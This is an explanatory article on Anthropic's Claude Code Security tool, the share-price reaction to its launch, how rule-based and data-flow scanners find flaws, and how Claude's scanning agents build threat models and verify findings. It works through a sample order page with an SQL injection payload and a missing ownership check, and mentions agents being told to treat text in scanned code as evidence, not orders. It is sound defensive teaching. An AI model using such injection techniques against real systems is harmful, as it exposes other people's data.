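# Claude Code Security and the Fall in Cybersecurity Shares, February 2026

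## What Anthropic released on 20 February 2026

Claude Code Security uses an AI model to read a company's source code, report security flaws and propose fixes for people to approve. The AI company Anthropic released it on Friday 20 February 2026. Shares in many cybersecurity companies fell that day and again on the next trading day, although most of those companies sell something other than code scanning. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Claude Security. As of December 2026, it is still in beta, meaning customers can use it but Anthropic does not yet consider it finished.

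Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) announced Claude Code Security as a "limited research preview", an early version for customers willing to help improve it. Customers on two of Anthropic's business plans, Enterprise and Team, could apply. So could maintainers of open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic offered the maintainers free access and promised to speed up their applications. Some news reports put the launch on 19 or 21 February, but Anthropic's announcement is dated 20 February.

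The tool was an addition to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A developer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, and a Claude model reads the project's files, changes code and runs commands until it has finished. Developers can use Claude Code in a terminal (a text window for typing commands), in the VS Code editor, as a desktop application or on the web. Claude Code Security was part of the web version and showed its results in its own dashboard.

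### The vocabulary of software flaws

Source code is the text programmers write, which computers turn into a running program. A product's codebase is all of its source code, usually kept in one or more repositories, which also store a history of every change.

A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that is known for tight security and that organisations use to run firewalls, illustrates the other terms. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the flaw had been in the code for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. A software flaw that someone could use to break security is called a vulnerability. A working method of using it is an exploit, which here is the particular connection that crashes the machine. OpenBSD's maintainers did not know about the flaw, which made it a zero-day. Anthropic found it with one of its Claude models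 and told the maintainers, who removed it with a change to the code, called a patch.

A finding is a suspected vulnerability that a scanner reports, and a false positive is a finding that turns out not to be a real vulnerability. Triage is the work of deciding which findings are real and which to fix first. Someone has to investigate a finding to learn whether it is real, so false positives take up working hours even when they do no other harm. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that bugs invented by AI models were placing a growing and undue burden on open-source developers.

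Partner organisations around the world publish publicly known vulnerabilities in a common catalogue. Each entry, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), has a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. Professionals use the entries to make sure they are discussing the same flaw, as OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains. A CVE count therefore measures published flaws and is much more reliable than a count of findings.

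### Anthropic's reasons, and the work behind the tool

Anthropic argued that there are too few security staff to deal with all the vulnerabilities in software. It said conventional scanners mostly catch flaws that follow a known pattern, while the flaws attackers often use depend on context. Finding those takes skilled researchers, whose backlogs keep growing. A model that could do part of their reading would reduce their workload.

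This is plausible if finding flaws is the main bottleneck, but a team that already has a backlog of unfixed flaws gains little from a longer list. The tool helps such a team only if most of its findings are real and the proposed fixes save work, which is presumably why Anthropic emphasized checking findings and suggesting patches.

Anthropic's other reason was that attackers were also gaining the ability to find flaws in code with AI. It expected them to find exploitable weaknesses faster than ever, but argued that defenders who moved quickly could find the same weaknesses first and patch them. It also predicted that AI would soon scan a significant share of the world's code. This urgency is somewhat at odds with the decision to release the tool only as a limited preview, which Anthropic said would let it refine the tool with its first users and ensure responsible deployment.

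The announcement drew on more than a year of work that began with security competitions. Anthropic entered Claude in seven during 2025, most of them designed for human teams. Several were capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors solve security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text and score by submitting them. One was PicoCTF, the largest such contest for school and college students. Keane Lucas, a member of Anthropic's red team, which tests how its models could be misused, recalled in Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) that he entered Claude on a whim from a hotel. Claude solved 32 of the 41 challenges and came 297th out of 10,460 teams.

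Claude did worse in harder contests. At an invitation-only event run by Airbnb for teams from technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. It solved no challenges in PlaidCTF or the qualifying round for the DEF CON finals, two of the most difficult competitions, though about 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved none.

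Claude also competed in two rounds of a collegiate contest in which teams keep a network running while the organisers attack it. It placed 10th of 28 in the first round, where the attackers went easier on it, and 6th of 9 in the second, where it had no physical equipment such as security cameras to protect. It was never able to log on to one of the servers, which showed every visitor an animated aquarium, because the animation took up all the space the model had for text.

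Anthropic next worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy research laboratory. PNNL researchers used Claude to speed up adversary emulation, which means rebuilding a known attack so that defenders can test whether their protections would stop it. They built an agent called ALOHA around the model. A defender types in a description of the attack, and ALOHA works out the steps and runs them against a copy of the target with no outside connection.

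PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that, in a trial on a simulated water treatment plant, an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, while such work typically takes weeks. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, when a tool the researchers had supplied to bypass a Windows security feature failed, Claude switched to a different known technique. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had superseded well before the February launch.

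Claude Code Security reads a large body of ordinary code for flaws that nobody has reported, which neither the contests nor the water plant quite tested. The closest precedent came with a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Releases New Model That’s Adept at Financial Research* (2026) that it appeared on 5 February, days after Anthropic's move into legal services had pushed down the shares of older software companies. Anthropic described the model as more reliable in large codebases and better at reviewing code and catching its own mistakes. A trial version could read a million tokens, or word fragments, at once.

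On the same day, Carlini and colleagues published an experiment in which they put Opus 4.6 on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with the latest versions of open-source projects. They gave it the usual debugging and testing tools but no instructions for using them. The model found flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, and Anthropic put the total at over 500. Fifteen days later, Anthropic was offering customers a tool for finding flaws in their own code.

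### What has become of the product

On 7 April, between the preview of Claude Code Security and its next version, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged this general-purpose model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It kept the model off general sale out of concern that Mythos could make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft use Mythos to look for flaws in important software, both their own and open-source. Two big security vendors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among the launch partners.

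About 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to roughly 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it announced that Glasswing's members would move into its Cyber Verification Program, which lets vetted security professionals use its models with fewer blocks on security work. Newer versions have replaced the preview, most recently *Claude Mythos 5.2* in November. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that limit what it will do in cybersecurity and biology.

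Claude Code Security became Claude Security on 30 April, when Anthropic opened it to all Enterprise customers as a public beta. *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) reported that hundreds of organisations had tried the preview and had asked for ongoing coverage instead of one-off audits. The new version let them schedule scans or target a particular folder. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and four other technology partners were building the same model into their own products.

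The beta excluded the Team customers who had been eligible in February. Anthropic said access for them and for Max subscribers was "coming soon", and Techzine's *Anthropic Claude Security available to all Enterprise customers* reported the same.

Those customers got a separate scanner, the Claude Security plugin, which runs inside a user's own Claude Code session on whatever models the user's account includes. Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026) places the plugin's release in that week, and Build Fast with AI's *Claude Security Plugin* (2026) gives the day as 22 July. Unlike the hosted product, the plugin also suits organisations whose rules forbid Anthropic to keep any of their data.

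On 21 August Anthropic moved the hosted product to Claude Mythos 5. Enterprise customers could now have the restricted model scan their code without getting direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from letting a user steer such a model directly. Someone who receives only a list of findings and suggested patches has much less to misuse.

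The largest change to how the product works came on 21 October. Until then, customers started each scan themselves or scheduled it. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* that Claude Security now makes one deep scan of the code and then keeps checking changes, adjusting the depth of each check to the change's risk and complexity. It also tracks each finding until it is fixed, and writes a threat model that the customer's team can correct. The threat model describes what the system must protect and who might attack it.

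Thousands of organisations had found over a million vulnerabilities with the product since April, according to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) cautioned in *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* that this figure comes from the vendor. It has no accompanying false-positive rate, so it is better evidence of heavy use than of accuracy.

Anthropic retired the earlier version on 23 November and copied most customers' findings into the new one. Projects that had been scanned on a schedule normally switched to continuous scanning automatically. Customers pay for the tokens a scan uses, with no platform fee, so the change could alter their bills. Until 31 December, eligible organisations receive credits of up to $25,000 a month for at most two months. Scanning inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic checks on code, was reported in early December. Smith (2026), in *When AI Writes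 the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, described it as a way to catch vulnerabilities in a pull request, a proposed change awaiting review. The plugin runs these scans and can block a change from being merged.

Anthropic never restored Team access to the hosted product. In late November, its product page, *Claude Security*, still listed the public beta as open only to Enterprise customers, and *Use Claude Security* listed the same restriction in December. Companies on the Team plan can run the plugin, which is available on any paid plan, but scans on Mythos are still limited to Enterprise customers.

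The offer to open-source maintainers has also changed since February. The hosted product now requires an Enterprise plan, and its terms forbid scanning open-source projects outside the customer's own codebase. Maintainers can instead use Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a separate free service launched in October. It accepts established projects that matter to the security of many users, and it sends them the model's reports without human review.

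## How rule-based scanners find flaws, and which flaws they miss

Static analysis examines a program's code for errors without running the program. Static analysis for security flaws is called static application security testing, or SAST. A conventional SAST product checks code against rules that people have written to describe what flaws look like. Anthropic compared Claude Code Security with these rule-based scanners.

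Security teams also use other automated tests. Dynamic testing runs the program on chosen inputs and examines the results. Fuzzing runs it on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and other gross misbehaviour. Dependency scanning checks the outside libraries a program includes against databases of known vulnerabilities. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021), in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, published by the US standards agency NIST, recommend combining all of these with static analysis. A test run produces few false positives, but it covers only the inputs someone tried, and static analysis can find some of the flaws that those inputs miss.

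### An order page with two flaws

Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their past orders. A customer who has logged in follows a link to `/order?id=1337`, and the shop runs this code, written in Python:

```
1  @login_required
2  def show_order(request):
3      order_id = request.GET["id"]
4      sql = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + order_id
5      cursor.execute(sql)
6      return render(request, "order.html", {"orders": cursor.fetchall()})
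```

Line 3 takes the order number from the link. Line 4 adds it to the end of a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Line 5 sends the command to the database, and line 6 displays whatever the database returns.

Line 4 contains a flaw called SQL injection. Visitors can put anything they like after `id=`, and it becomes part of the command. If someone enters `1337 OR 1=1`, the database looks for rows where the order number is 1337 or where one equals one. That is true of every row, so the page lists every order in the shop. The usual repair is to send the command and the order number separately, so that the database treats the number only as a value to look up:

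```
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", [order_id])
```

This repair leaves another flaw in the page. Line 1 checks that the visitor has logged in, but no line checks whether order 1337 belongs to that visitor. A customer who changes the number to 1338 sees someone else's order. This is broken access control, a flaw that lets a user see or do something the program should have refused. Specialists call this variety an insecure direct object reference. Attackers exploit it frequently, according to *Preventing web application access control abuse*, a joint warning from the Australian and US government agencies ACSC, CISA and NSA.

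### Matching patterns

The crudest way to look for injection flaws is to search the code for risky words. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* (2023), an introduction to the scanner CodeQL, explains that this works badly because a search for places where a program reads a web request also turns up comments that mention requests and harmless functions with "request" in their names.

Early scanners such as Flawfinder and RATS split code into its basic units, as a compiler does, which let them skip comments. They then compared function names with a list of dangerous functions. Later scanners built a syntax tree, which represents how the parts of each statement fit together. A rule that uses the tree can be more selective and might, for example, report every call to `execute` except those whose argument is fixed text.

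That rule would report line 5 of the order page. But it would also report a command built from two fixed pieces of the shop's own text, which no visitor could influence. The rule checks the form of the call but not where the text came from.

Pattern matching works better when the whole flaw is visible in one place. A password written into the code is a mistake wherever it appears, and so is an outdated encryption method. GitHub gives the example of an application left running in debug mode.

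### Following the data

Unlike pattern matching, data-flow analysis follows a value through a program from where it enters to where the program uses it. To find injection flaws, scanners use a version called taint tracking. The scanner marks as tainted any data that a user could have supplied, then works out where that data can go.

A taint-tracking rule specifies sources, where untrusted data comes in, and sinks, operations that untrusted data makes dangerous. It can also specify sanitizers, steps that make the data safe. In Semgrep, another scanner, rule writers describe each of these with a small pattern.

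A rule that covers the order page could name anything read from `request.GET` as a source, the command text given to `execute` as a sink, and conversion to a whole number as a sanitizer. The analysis then goes like this:

1. Line 3 reads from `request.GET`, so the scanner marks `order_id` as tainted.
2. Line 4 joins `order_id` to some fixed text and stores the result in `sql`. This is a new value, but it derives from a tainted one, so the scanner marks `sql` as well.
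3. Line 5 passes `sql` to `execute` as the command text. No sanitizer has intervened, so the scanner reports a finding and shows the route from line 3 to line 5.

Plain data-flow analysis would lose track of the value at line 4, because it follows values only while they stay unchanged. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example `y = x + 1`. If `x` is untrusted, plain analysis marks only `x`, while taint tracking also marks `y`.

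The rule reports nothing on the repaired page, because the tainted number still reaches the database but no longer as part of the command text. So a rule that nobody wrote for this shop can distinguish the dangerous page from the safe one. CodeQL's default set for Python includes a rule of this kind, and GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* rates the rule's precision as high.

### Anthropic's description of the older tools

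Anthropic wrote at the launch that static analysis is typically rule-based, meaning it "matches code against known vulnerability patterns". *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a guide to the launch from the think tank CSIS, repeated the description. The description fits a rule that looks for exposed passwords.

Anthropic's description understates what data-flow analysis can do. A good taint-tracking rule could find the injection even if the shop's programmers had passed the order number through ten functions on its way to the database, in an arrangement no other program has used. The rule only has to specify the source, the sink and the sanitizers in advance. Anthropic is right to the extent that a scanner will miss an injection whose source or sink is absent from its rules.

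CodeQL and Semgrep trace data through code, though Anthropic listed "tracing how data moves through your application" among the things its tool does instead of scanning for known patterns. In 2021, Black and colleagues wrote that a static scanner reasons about code "in somewhat the same fashion as a human code reviewer", which is close to the comparison Anthropic later made for Claude.

Data-flow analysis is common in security analyzers. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 analyzers from research papers published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 169 used data-flow analysis and 40 used pattern matching, with some using both. The proportions may differ among commercial products, since the survey drew only on academic papers.

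### False positives and missed routes

A data-flow scanner works from a model of the program, and the model is never exact. GitHub's documentation gives several reasons: the source code of library functions may be unavailable, some behaviour is determined only when the program runs, and two names can refer to the same piece of memory, so that a change made through one affects the other. When it is unclear whether data can flow between two points, the scanner's designers must choose between assuming that it can, which produces false positives, and assuming that it can't, which misses flaws.

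Erring towards more flow is called over-approximation. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a scanner that marks a whole array, or list of values, as tainted once the program stores one tainted value in it. If the shop kept the tainted order number and the name of a database table in the same array, and built a command from the table name alone, the scanner would report an injection that cannot happen. Approximation was the most common limitation in the survey, mentioned in 52 of the 99 papers that discussed any limitations.

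False positives also arise when the code contains a safeguard that the rules don't cover. The shop's programmers might have written a function, say `clean_id`, that rejects anything except digits. Scanners come with a list of common sanitizers, but `clean_id` would not be on it, so the finding would keep appearing until someone added the function to the rule or dismissed the finding by hand. Black and colleagues note more generally that tools usually cannot determine whether another part of an application already makes a weakness harmless.

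When a scanner misses a route, the cause is often a limit on how far it tracks the data. Tracking data between functions takes more computing time and memory than tracking it within one. Semgrep tracks data across functions only in its paid version, and across files only for some programming languages. If the shop read the order number in one function and built the command in another, Semgrep's free version could miss even the SQL injection.

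### Why teams run them on every change

Rule-based scanners are still well suited to routine use, because the same version of a scanner, running the same rules on the same code, should produce the same findings every time. A team can therefore use one as an automatic gate that checks each proposed change before anyone merges it, and blocks the change if it adds a new finding. Black and colleagues recommend automating static analysis in this way, and point out that it can run on every commit, which is a recorded change to the code. If the gate gave different answers on different runs, programmers would have to work out whether their change or the scanner was responsible.

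The tools also run quickly, and several capable ones are free, so teams can use them often. Some show warnings in the programmer's editor, and teams can scan an entire large system every night. The findings usually identify the file and line, and sometimes the whole route the data takes. A good rule for SQL injection can be reused in every project that has the same language and database library.

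### The check that isn't there

Anthropic's other claim, that static analysis often misses broken access control and flaws in business logic, is much better supported. Black and colleagues had already listed access control among the things that are difficult for static tools. Hermann and colleagues found that only about a tenth of the analyzers they reviewed dealt with access control as a security feature.

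After the order page's SQL command is repaired, the taint-tracking rule finds nothing to report, yet any customer can still read any order. A stricter rule could flag every order number that passes from a link to the database, but it would also flag secure pages, which need the number to look up the order. The flaw is that the page doesn't check whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and a rule cannot match code that is missing.

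A rule could instead report every page that lacks such a comparison, but many pages don't need one. Semgrep gives the example of a shop where `/order/1337` should be private while `/article/1234` is a public page. The code behind the two can be almost identical, but only the order page needs a check, because of what orders and articles are for.

SQL injection is a flaw whatever the application is for. *ABSENTIA* (2026) explains that one definition of an injection flaw works for a whole programming language and its libraries, while the access rule a page must enforce depends on the application. For example, shops all want to stop visitors from rewriting their database commands, but each has its own policy on who may see what.

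It is possible to state exactly what a correct check must do. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) ranks a user's authority over an object as none, read, write or full, numbered 0 to 3. Reading needs at least level 1, and creating, changing or deleting needs at least level 2. Whenever a request selects an object, the user must hold enough authority over it before the access takes effect. A check earlier on the same path through the code must have established this, and the check has to meet four conditions:

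- It acts for the user who has logged in. Comparing the order's customer with a customer number taken from the link would fail, since the visitor can change both.
- It concerns the object in question. The login check on line 1 fails here, because it has nothing to do with any particular order.
- It ends the request if the user fails it. Recording a warning and showing the order anyway is not enough.
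- It is strong enough for the operation. Permission to view an order would not justify cancelling it.

This must hold on every path, so a single forgotten branch breaks it. The definition is general, but someone still has to supply the shop's policy on who has which authority over an order.

Semgrep has customers write their own rules to catch such flaws. The shop could write one that reports any function that uses a number from the link to fetch an order without checking that the order belongs to the logged-in user. This rule would catch the flaw, but only because its author had already decided that orders are private and knew how the shop records who owns them. Invoices and delivery addresses might each need their own rule.

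CodeQL does have a ready-made rule for such flaws in C#, another programming language. GitHub's *Insecure Direct Object Reference* rates the rule's precision as medium and does not list it in the default set. According to GitHub's *Predicate hasInsecureDirectObjectReference*, the rule looks for methods (functions belonging to a larger unit of code) that modify a user-chosen resource without checking anything about the user. The order page only displays an order, so the rule would miss a C# version of it. GitHub's *Class ActionMethod* describes how CodeQL uses clues such as a method's name or file path to determine whether the method should have a check.

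The same rule can also flag safe pages. alensiljak (2024), in *False positive*, a complaint on CodeQL's public issue tracker, described dozens of apparent false positives in one C# project. The project checked permissions through its own system, which the rule did not recognise. The reply was that general rules could hardly be expected to recognise it, and that unless someone had a better idea, the developers would have to dismiss the findings themselves.

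Researchers have tried to get round the problem by inferring an application's policy from its code. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes several such tools. MACE checks that a program consistently enforces the permissions surrounding its database operations. If nine of the shop's pages checked that an order belonged to the customer before accessing it and the tenth did not, this kind of analysis could flag the tenth. BolaRay starts from four common permission arrangements in applications that use databases. A link between the orders table and the customers table would strongly suggest that each order belongs to one customer, so a tool like BolaRay might well catch the flaw on the order page.

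Static analysis can therefore find some missing checks. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* calls detection of these flaws relatively mature. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (2025) is more critical, because such tools depend on predefined permission models that do not fit every application. Both assessments seem reasonable. The shop is an easy case as long as each order has one owner. It gets harder if the recipient of a gift may track the parcel but not see the price, or if support staff may open an order only while a complaint is pending.

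Business-logic flaws, in which a program carries out the wrong policy for the business it serves, can give a scanner even less evidence. A shop's program might accept the same discount voucher twice from one customer, even if every line of code is valid and no untrusted text reaches a dangerous operation. Some shops want customers to reuse their vouchers, so a scanner cannot treat reuse as an error unless the code, its documentation or a custom rule records that this shop does not.

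## How Claude reads a codebase and decides what to report

A rule can protect the shop's orders only after somebody has written down that they are private. Anthropic has a model infer much of an application's policy from its code and lets the customer correct the model's mistakes.

In February Anthropic gave only an outline of how Claude Code Security would review code. It said the tool would read code as a human researcher does, working out how the parts of a program interact and how data moves between them. Claude would then re-examine each finding, trying to prove or disprove it, and rate the remaining findings for severity and confidence. Anthropic did not mention threat models, levels of effort or how many agents took part.

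Most of the detail comes from later versions. By December 2026 Anthropic had documented both the hosted product, Claude Security, and the Claude Security plugin. The plugin gives the clearest view of how a scan works, because its source is public and Anthropic says it is based on the same technology as the hosted product. The hosted product may well differ in places.

A scan uses many agents, each a Claude model working on one task with its own instructions, tools and record of what it has done so far. The scan of an online shop that follows is an invented example.

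### Connecting the code and mapping it

A customer of the hosted product creates a project and connects up to eight repositories to it. For code on GitHub, an owner of the customer's account installs an app and chooses which repositories it may read. For other services, such as GitLab or Bitbucket, the customer supplies the repository's address and an access token.

In April Anthropic had customers pick one repository for each scan. Connecting several helps Claude tell whether a check is missing, because a company may keep its web pages in one repository and the code that enforces permissions in another. Customers can also mark a repository as context only, so that Claude reads it but reports nothing in it. If a repository is very large, they can limit the scan to certain folders, and Claude may still consult the rest.

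The plugin instead works on a folder on the user's own computer, and Claude Code has to stay open until the scan ends.

Claude next maps the code. According to gmagazine, a scan in version 0.10.0 of the plugin began with an inventory that divided the repository into components. The inventory had to include every top-level folder or record why one was skipped. The shop's components might be the customer website, the payment code and a tool for warehouse staff.

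Dividing the code lets agents work in parallel without all reporting the same easy flaws, but only up to a point. Anthropic's guide *Using LLMs to secure source code* (Yan and Dattani, 2026) mentions a team that added more areas and more agents and got "tons of issues", most of them duplicates.

### Writing the threat model

Before the hosted product's first scan, Claude writes a threat model from the code. The customer's team can edit it and add documents, such as descriptions of the system's architecture. Claude then uses it to decide what to flag and how to rate it. The shop's threat model might include these statements:

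- Orders contain names, addresses and purchases, and each customer may see only their own.
- Anyone on the internet can open a customer account, so a logged-in customer may be an attacker.
- Warehouse staff may see every order, using a separate tool that works only on the company's network.

The plugin has changed how it handles this stage. In July, Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* listed building a threat model as part of the scan. In version 0.10.0, a separate agent built a threat model for each component, noting where outside data entered, which operations were dangerous and which files a later agent had to read in full.

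Anthropic no longer listed the step in December. The plugin now has a separate command that drafts a threat model by reading the code and asking the user about the system. The user checks and saves the draft, and can name it when requesting a scan to make sure the scan reads it.

Yan and Dattani think the most common cause of false positives is misjudging trust boundaries. A trust boundary separates the data and people a system can rely on from those it can't. For instance, a model might report that an attacker could put a dangerous value in a settings file when only the company's administrators can edit it.

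One team reportedly had a false-positive rate of 40%, even though its findings were reproducible and came with working demonstrations of the attacks. The developers had dismissed the findings because the flaws didn't fit the project's threat model. Another team's head of security said the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us."

A third team reported that 90% of findings were exploitable when the threat model was well defined. The figure comes from one team's experience rather than a controlled comparison, and well-documented systems may be easier to scan for other reasons.

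### What source code cannot show

A threat model drawn only from code has gaps, because much of what determines whether a flaw matters is somewhere else:

- **Deployment settings.** The code for the warehouse tool may be identical whether the company offers it on the open internet or only over a private network. The version in the repository may also differ from the one in use.
- **Infrastructure.** A firewall in front of the shop may block SQL injection, or a separate login service may turn strangers away before they reach the page. Some databases can also hide rows that belong to other users, and an administrator may have switched this on without recording it in the repository.
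- **User behaviour.** The code does not show whether warehouse staff share one password, or whether customers post pictures of parcels with the order number on the label.

Yan's (2026) talk *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*, which has the same title as the guide, adds design decisions that nobody wrote down and fixes that only the engineers on call remember. People have to supply these facts. In the hosted product, they can edit the threat model directly, or explain in the project's chat why a finding is wrong and ask Claude to update it. In the plugin, they can type notes or name up to ten files for the scan to read.

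Once the plugin has a threat model, it can also review an earlier report. For each finding, it records whether the conditions the attack needs are met, not met or not shown in anything Claude read. The team can use the last category to work out what to ask whoever runs the system.

#### How a wrong statement hides a flaw

Suppose the order page began as a tool for warehouse staff, and the shop later opened it to customers. If the threat model still lists staff as the page's only users, with permission to see every order, the missing ownership check looks like intended behaviour. An agent could notice that the page displays any order and still have no reason to report it.

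Anthropic warns plugin users that a wrong statement can hide a vulnerability, and tells them to supply only current, trustworthy notes and files. Documents that weren't written for the scan carry the same risk, because the plugin also takes into account statements about trusted users and intended behaviour in a project's README (its introductory file) and security policy.

Google Cloud raises the same problem about connecting models to company documents, which are often outdated or contradictory. A model that retrieves an old diagram may confidently describe a safe route that no longer exists.

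If a threat model wrongly calls something safe, the mistake produces no finding, so nobody has a reason to go back and check it. The opposite mistake, such as treating staff as attackers, is easier to correct because it produces false positives that someone complains about. Every claim of safety in a threat model is therefore worth checking by hand, especially any claim that a service is internal or that a group of users is trusted.

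### Looking for flaws

Version 0.10.0 of the plugin assigned one research agent to each combination of component and flaw category. One agent might look for access-control flaws in the shop's customer website while another looked for injection flaws in the payment code. A sweep then covered whatever these assignments had missed.

Oleksii Nikiforov, an engineer who blogs as nikiforovall (2026), read the plugin's source in July. He found that its research agents could search and read files, run commands and use a read-only helper to look things up. They were instructed not to build or run the program under review, and to treat any text in it as evidence rather than as orders. The plugin's scan was therefore literally static analysis, but a model chose what to read and how to interpret it.

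Anthropic's staff give such agents fairly little direction. Yan and Dattani found that long checklists made models less creative and led them to discover fewer new kinds of bugs. They recommend explaining the purpose of the scan and what counts as a worthwhile finding, then leaving the method to the model. Yan suggests an instruction as short as "Look for where untrusted data hits the trust boundary."

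This is how an agent might come across the shop's missing check. With the SQL injection repaired, the order page looks like this:

```
1  @login_required
2  def show_order(request):
3      order_id = request.GET["id"]
4      cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", [order_id])
5      return render(request, "order.html", {"orders": cursor.fetchall()})
```

The agent follows the order number from the link on line 3 to the database on line 4 and sees that line 4 asks only for a matching number. It then looks at how the shop treats similar records, and finds this on the invoice page:

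```
cursor.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = %s AND customer_id = %s",
    [invoice_id, request.user.customer_id])
```

The invoice page returns a record only if it belongs to the logged-in customer. The orders table also has a `customer_id` column, the order page displays a delivery address, and the threat model lists orders as private. Together, these individually weak clues suggest that the order page should have checked ownership too.

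Some research tools that infer permissions could use the invoice page or the database column in a similar way. The model can also use the text of a web page, a comment or a document, and nobody has to specify beforehand which kinds of clue count. The drawback is that it's impossible to predict which clues it will notice.

The code's history can also help, and Anthropic lists reading it among the hosted product's abilities. Yan and Dattani describe a team that went through hundreds of past security fixes and asked the model whether each was complete and whether the same fix was needed elsewhere. It found three exploitable flaws in an hour. If the shop had once added the ownership comparison to its invoice page, that change would be a good reason to check whether orders needed it too.

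### Trying to disprove each finding

The research agents should report anything plausible, even if it may turn out to be wrong. Other agents then try to disprove each suspicion. Anthropic separates the two jobs because, when it earlier had the same agents do both, they discarded real flaws that a separate check would have confirmed, according to Yan and Dattani.

The verifying agent shouldn't see the first agent's reasoning either, because it may simply agree. Yan and Dattani recommend giving the verifier only the written finding, or a demonstration of the attack, along with the code.

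In the version of the plugin that Nikiforov read, three verifiers examined each candidate without seeing one another's votes. One checked whether an attacker could reach the code, a second assessed what harm would result, and a third checked whether an existing defence already prevented the attack. Each had to assume the candidate was a false positive unless it could confirm a complete route from data the attacker controls to a dangerous operation, with no effective defence, and cite a file and line for each part.

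An ordinary program counted the votes, so no model could overrule them. It kept a finding only if all three verifiers returned a vote and at least two voted that it was real.

For the order page, the three might proceed as follows:

- The verifier concerned with reach confirms that the page is part of the public website and that anyone can open a customer account.
- The verifier concerned with harm reads `order.html` and finds that the page shows the buyer's name, address and purchases.
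- The verifier concerned with defences looks for an ownership check elsewhere, such as in code that runs before every page or in the database's configuration files. It finds the login requirement on line 1 but nothing that concerns a particular order.

All three verifiers vote that the flaw is real. The requirement to cite lines suits SQL injection better than this flaw, because a missing check has no line to cite. A verifier can at most cite the route from line 3 to line 5 and list the places where it looked. If the live database hides other customers' rows and no file records this, all three will be wrong.

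Nikiforov points out that this system discards some real flaws along with the false ones. To limit this, its instructions warn verifiers that rejecting a real flaw because of an imagined defence is as bad as inventing a flaw. Three votes are also weaker evidence than they look if the same model casts all of them, because it may misread unfamiliar code the same way each time. Yan and Dattani suggest using different models or having verifiers take different angles, and the plugin Nikiforov examined did the latter.

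Yan and Dattani report that, across the teams they worked with, adding this kind of adversarial verifier roughly halved the share of findings that were not exploitable. They do not give sample sizes, and the teams were Anthropic's partners and customers.

Running the program gives firmer evidence than reading its code. In Yan's talk, a verifier sends a request to a test copy of an order service and gets customers' personal data back. The shop could create two test customers, log in as one and ask for the other's order. Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026), a free example of a scanning system that customers can adapt, warns users to expect more false positives among findings from reading alone than among those confirmed by running the code. A failed demonstration proves less than a successful one, since the agent may have built it badly.

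### Rating what remains

Severity is how bad a flaw would be in this particular system, and confidence is how likely the finding is to be real. A finding can score high on one and low on the other. For example, an agent may find inconclusive evidence that strangers can empty the shop's database, or conclusive evidence that a page reveals something trivial.

In December Anthropic defined four levels of severity for the hosted product:

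| Severity | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Anyone who can reach the system over the network can use the flaw, without a login, a victim's help or special conditions, and can both read and change data | Strangers can run their own code on a service that faces the internet |
| High | The impact is serious, but the attacker needs a login or a victim's action, or can do only part of the damage, such as reading data without changing it | An SQL injection lets a logged-in attacker read and alter data |
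| Medium | The impact is limited, such as the loss of a little non-sensitive data, and the attack has one realistic precondition, such as a login | An SQL injection shows a logged-in attacker a few harmless fields |
| Low | The impact is limited, and the attacker needs a login or a nearby position on the network, plus special conditions they can't control | Tiny differences in response time leak information to someone nearby who sends thousands of requests |

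SQL injection appears at two levels because the type of flaw does not determine the severity. The shop's missing ownership check would probably be High because it lets an attacker read orders containing people's addresses, even though the attacker needs a customer account and can't change the orders.

The same mistake could be rated anywhere on the scale. If the page needed no login and let visitors change orders as well as read them, the flaw would be Critical. If the page showed only whether a parcel had left the warehouse, the flaw would be Medium. If the shop also used long random codes instead of order numbers, the flaw would be Low, because an attacker would have to come across someone else's code by luck.

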